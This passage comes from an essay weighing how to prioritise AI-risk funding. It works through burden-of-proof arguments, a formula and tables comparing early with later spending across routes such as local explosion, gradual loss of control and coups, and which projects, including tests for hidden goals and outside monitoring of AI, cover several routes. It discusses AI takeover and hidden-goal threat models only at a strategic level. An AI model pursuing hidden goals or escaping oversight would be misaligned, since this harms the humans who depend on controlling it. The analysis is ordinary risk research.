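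Ben Garfinkel suggests that standoffs like this persist because evidence about misaligned AI is too hard to interpret to move people far from where they started. Some people initially put the risk near 50% and want evidence that AI is safe, while others, including Garfinkel, start much lower and want evidence that it is dangerous. He thinks people often first give a new existential risk something like a 10% chance, and that in about nine cases out of ten they would worry less if they understood it better. Climate scientists can gain that understanding from models and past temperatures, but AI researchers mostly have no comparable way to get it.

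The worry can still be rational. If a better understanding would lower the estimate from 10% to 1% in nine cases out of ten, it would have to raise it to 91% in the tenth for 10% to be the right estimate now. Until somebody finds out which case is real, 10% remains reasonable.

Cappelen and colleagues try to shift the burden of proof to the sceptics by asking them to explain how humanity will survive. That is a fair question, since confidence in survival also depends on assumptions about the future. But a sceptic who can't say how humanity will survive may still have no reason to think it won't. People in 1950 couldn't have described in detail how the world would avoid a nuclear war for the rest of the century.

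The burden of proof should probably depend on what someone is asking for. An argument that hasn't yet survived scrutiny may justify paying a few people to examine it, which is close to the minimal tracking effort that Hanson accepts, but it can't justify spending billions. Hanson told Dai that most researchers call for more money for their own field, so other people need a higher standard than the word of those who would receive it. Dai replied that he wasn't paid for this work, apart from some small prizes, and that Christiano was spending his own money on it. That answers the suspicion of greed, but it doesn't make the arguments more rigorous.

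### What a year of early work is worth

Even if we knew the exact probability of catastrophe, we would still need to know whether work done now can reduce it. In his 2019 post, Ngo credits Garfinkel with the point that AI could matter as much as the industrial revolution and still not be worth working on, if nobody has a feasible way to influence the long-term result. People during the industrial revolution may have had no such way to influence its long-term result.

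For a given sum of money, the advantage of spending it now over saving it is

*V = Σ pᵢ × Hᵢ × (aᵢ − bᵢ)*

Here *pᵢ* is the probability of route *i* and *Hᵢ* is the harm it would do. Spending the money now would cut that probability by a fraction *aᵢ*, and saving it to spend later would cut it by *bᵢ*. The difference *aᵢ − bᵢ* measures early leverage. Even a very likely route can add almost nothing to the sum if later work would be nearly as good.

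Suppose a local explosion has a 2% chance of causing a catastrophe, a gradual loss of control has a 10% chance, and the two catastrophes would be equally bad. A foundation has $10 million. Spending it now on the local explosion would reduce that risk by 1%, while saving it would achieve nothing, because the explosion would be over before anyone could spend the money. Spending it on gradual loss of control would reduce that risk by 0.5% if spent now and 0.4% if spent later.

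| Route | Probability | Reduction if spent now | Reduction if spent later | Advantage of acting early, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local explosion | 2% | 1% | 0 | 0.02 |
| Gradual loss of control, delay costs little | 10% | 0.5% | 0.4% | 0.01 |
| Gradual loss of control, delay costs more | 10% | 0.5% | 0.2% | 0.03 |

In the first two rows, the local explosion is five times less likely than the gradual route but gives twice as strong a reason to act early. This is the most plausible version of Hanson's position, since a local explosion could be the main reason to work on AI risk now without being the main danger. The last row changes only the effectiveness of later work. If society's growing dependence on AI makes that work only 0.2% effective, the gradual route gives the stronger reason.

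Nobody has measured any of these reductions, and people could easily be wrong about them by a factor of three, which is enough to reverse the result.

Hanson's own estimate for foom is much lower than 2%. At 0.2%, with everything else the same, foom contributes only 0.002 points, a fifth of what the gradual route contributes even when delay does little harm. Anyone who shares Hanson's doubts about foom can therefore treat it as the main reason for early work only if they also think that early work on every other route has almost no advantage over later work. Hanson does think roughly that, but showing that foom is unlikely doesn't support this claim about the other routes.

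A commenter on *Some disjunctive reasons for urgency on AI risk* used similar reasoning to argue that today's money should go to the foom scenario if foom has a 50% chance and a future without it would give enough warning to attract ten times as much funding. If each doubling of total effort is equally useful, as in Cotton-Barratt's first model, a dollar does ten times as much good if foom is coming, so foom is the better choice when its probability is above about 9%. The commenter is therefore right at 50%, but Hanson's estimate is below the threshold, so on his estimate the money should go elsewhere.

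In the same discussion, Dai pointed out that a researcher can't save her labour the way a foundation saves money. If she spends this year on something else, nobody gets an extra year of research in 2040. For her, the *b* in the formula is close to zero unless she spends the year on training or on earning money to give away later. She still has to decide whether AI risk is a better use of her year than any other problem, but Hanson's argument for saving is much weaker for her.

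### Work that helps against several routes

The formula sums over routes, but a project gets credit only for the routes it affects. Suppose a funder wants at least 0.02 points of risk reduction for every $10 million, and each of five routes has its own proposed $10 million project worth 0.01 points. None of the five meets the funder's threshold, and neither does a single $50 million programme that combines them. But a $10 million project that achieved 0.005 points on each of the five routes would be worth 0.025, and the funder should pay for it. Several weak reasons for early work can therefore add up to a strong one only if the same work serves them all.

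The advantage of shared work is even larger if survival requires many things to go right, as Soares thinks. If each of his fifteen requirements has an 80% chance of being met, a project that made one of them certain would raise the chance of survival from 3.5% to 4.4%. Raising all fifteen from 80% to 90% would raise the chance of survival to 20.6%. A very pessimistic list makes narrow projects look worse because some other failure would probably prevent survival anyway.

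The next table gives a rough idea of which routes some kinds of early work would affect.

| Work | Routes it helps against | Routes it could make worse |
|---|---|---|
| Proofs that an AI keeps its goals when it rewrites itself | Local explosion | None obvious |
| Tests for hidden goals | Local explosion, influence-seeking AI, military AI secretly loyal to one person | None obvious |
| Making AI follow its users' instructions | Takeover by misaligned AI | Misuse, coups |
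| Outside monitoring of AI that companies use internally | Local and industry-wide explosions, coups by company leaders | Coups by whoever controls the monitoring |
| Keeping the weights of dangerous models secret | Misuse | Concentration of power |
| Factories that can make vaccines quickly | Engineered pandemics | None obvious |

The last column matters because some remedies conflict with each other. *It’s 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (2026) describes the main tension as between control and distribution. To prevent misuse, a government might restrict open models, access to the most capable systems and publication of AI research. To prevent a few people from gaining too much power, it might want AI to be widely available, with companies and officials open about how they use it. The post argues that neither extreme is likely to work well.

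A restriction can therefore add a negative term to the formula. Suppose misuse and a coup each have a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe, and would do equal harm. A rule that reduces the risk of misuse by 4% (0.2 percentage points) and increases the risk of a coup by 2% (0.1 percentage points) lowers the total risk by 0.1 percentage points. Someone who thinks a coup is three times as likely would expect the same rule to do more harm than good.

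The choice between preventing accidents and learning from them raises a similar problem. Cappelen and colleagues imagine that in 2030 a safety device stops an AI from destroying a small city. Because the disaster is averted, nobody bans more powerful AI, and in 2040 a system that can defeat the device destroys humanity. People who think a ban is our best hope might therefore put more effort into using accidents to build political support for one. They might also prefer holding companies liable after an accident over licensing them beforehand. People who rely on overseeing AI would want to prevent as many accidents as possible.

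Cappelen and colleagues rightly don't claim that people should let every accident happen, since the deaths in the city would be certain and the ban that might follow is speculative. OpenAI's two-week pause after the attack on Hugging Face was much less than a worldwide ban.

Garfinkel shows that "losing control of the future" can mean different things, which can lead to different priorities. People might mean that individuals would have unusually little influence over their own lives, that future people would be unusually dissatisfied, or that humanity would miss a rare chance to coordinate. Garfinkel thinks all three could happen even if AI did roughly what its users wanted. He compares this to the Baruch Plan, a 1946 proposal for international control of nuclear weapons, which failed because of politics rather than the bomb's design. Someone who had assumed that alignment would nearly guarantee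 human control should therefore value alignment research somewhat less after reading him, and work on coordination somewhat more.

In 2019, Adamczewski asked people to say which argument had persuaded them. The answer has practical importance because the reason someone holds determines which evidence should change their plans. If AI companies keep overtaking one another every seven weeks, a funder who worries only about a local explosion should probably spend less. That evidence wouldn't reassure a funder who worries about coups by automated armies, because such coups don't depend on one company's lead.
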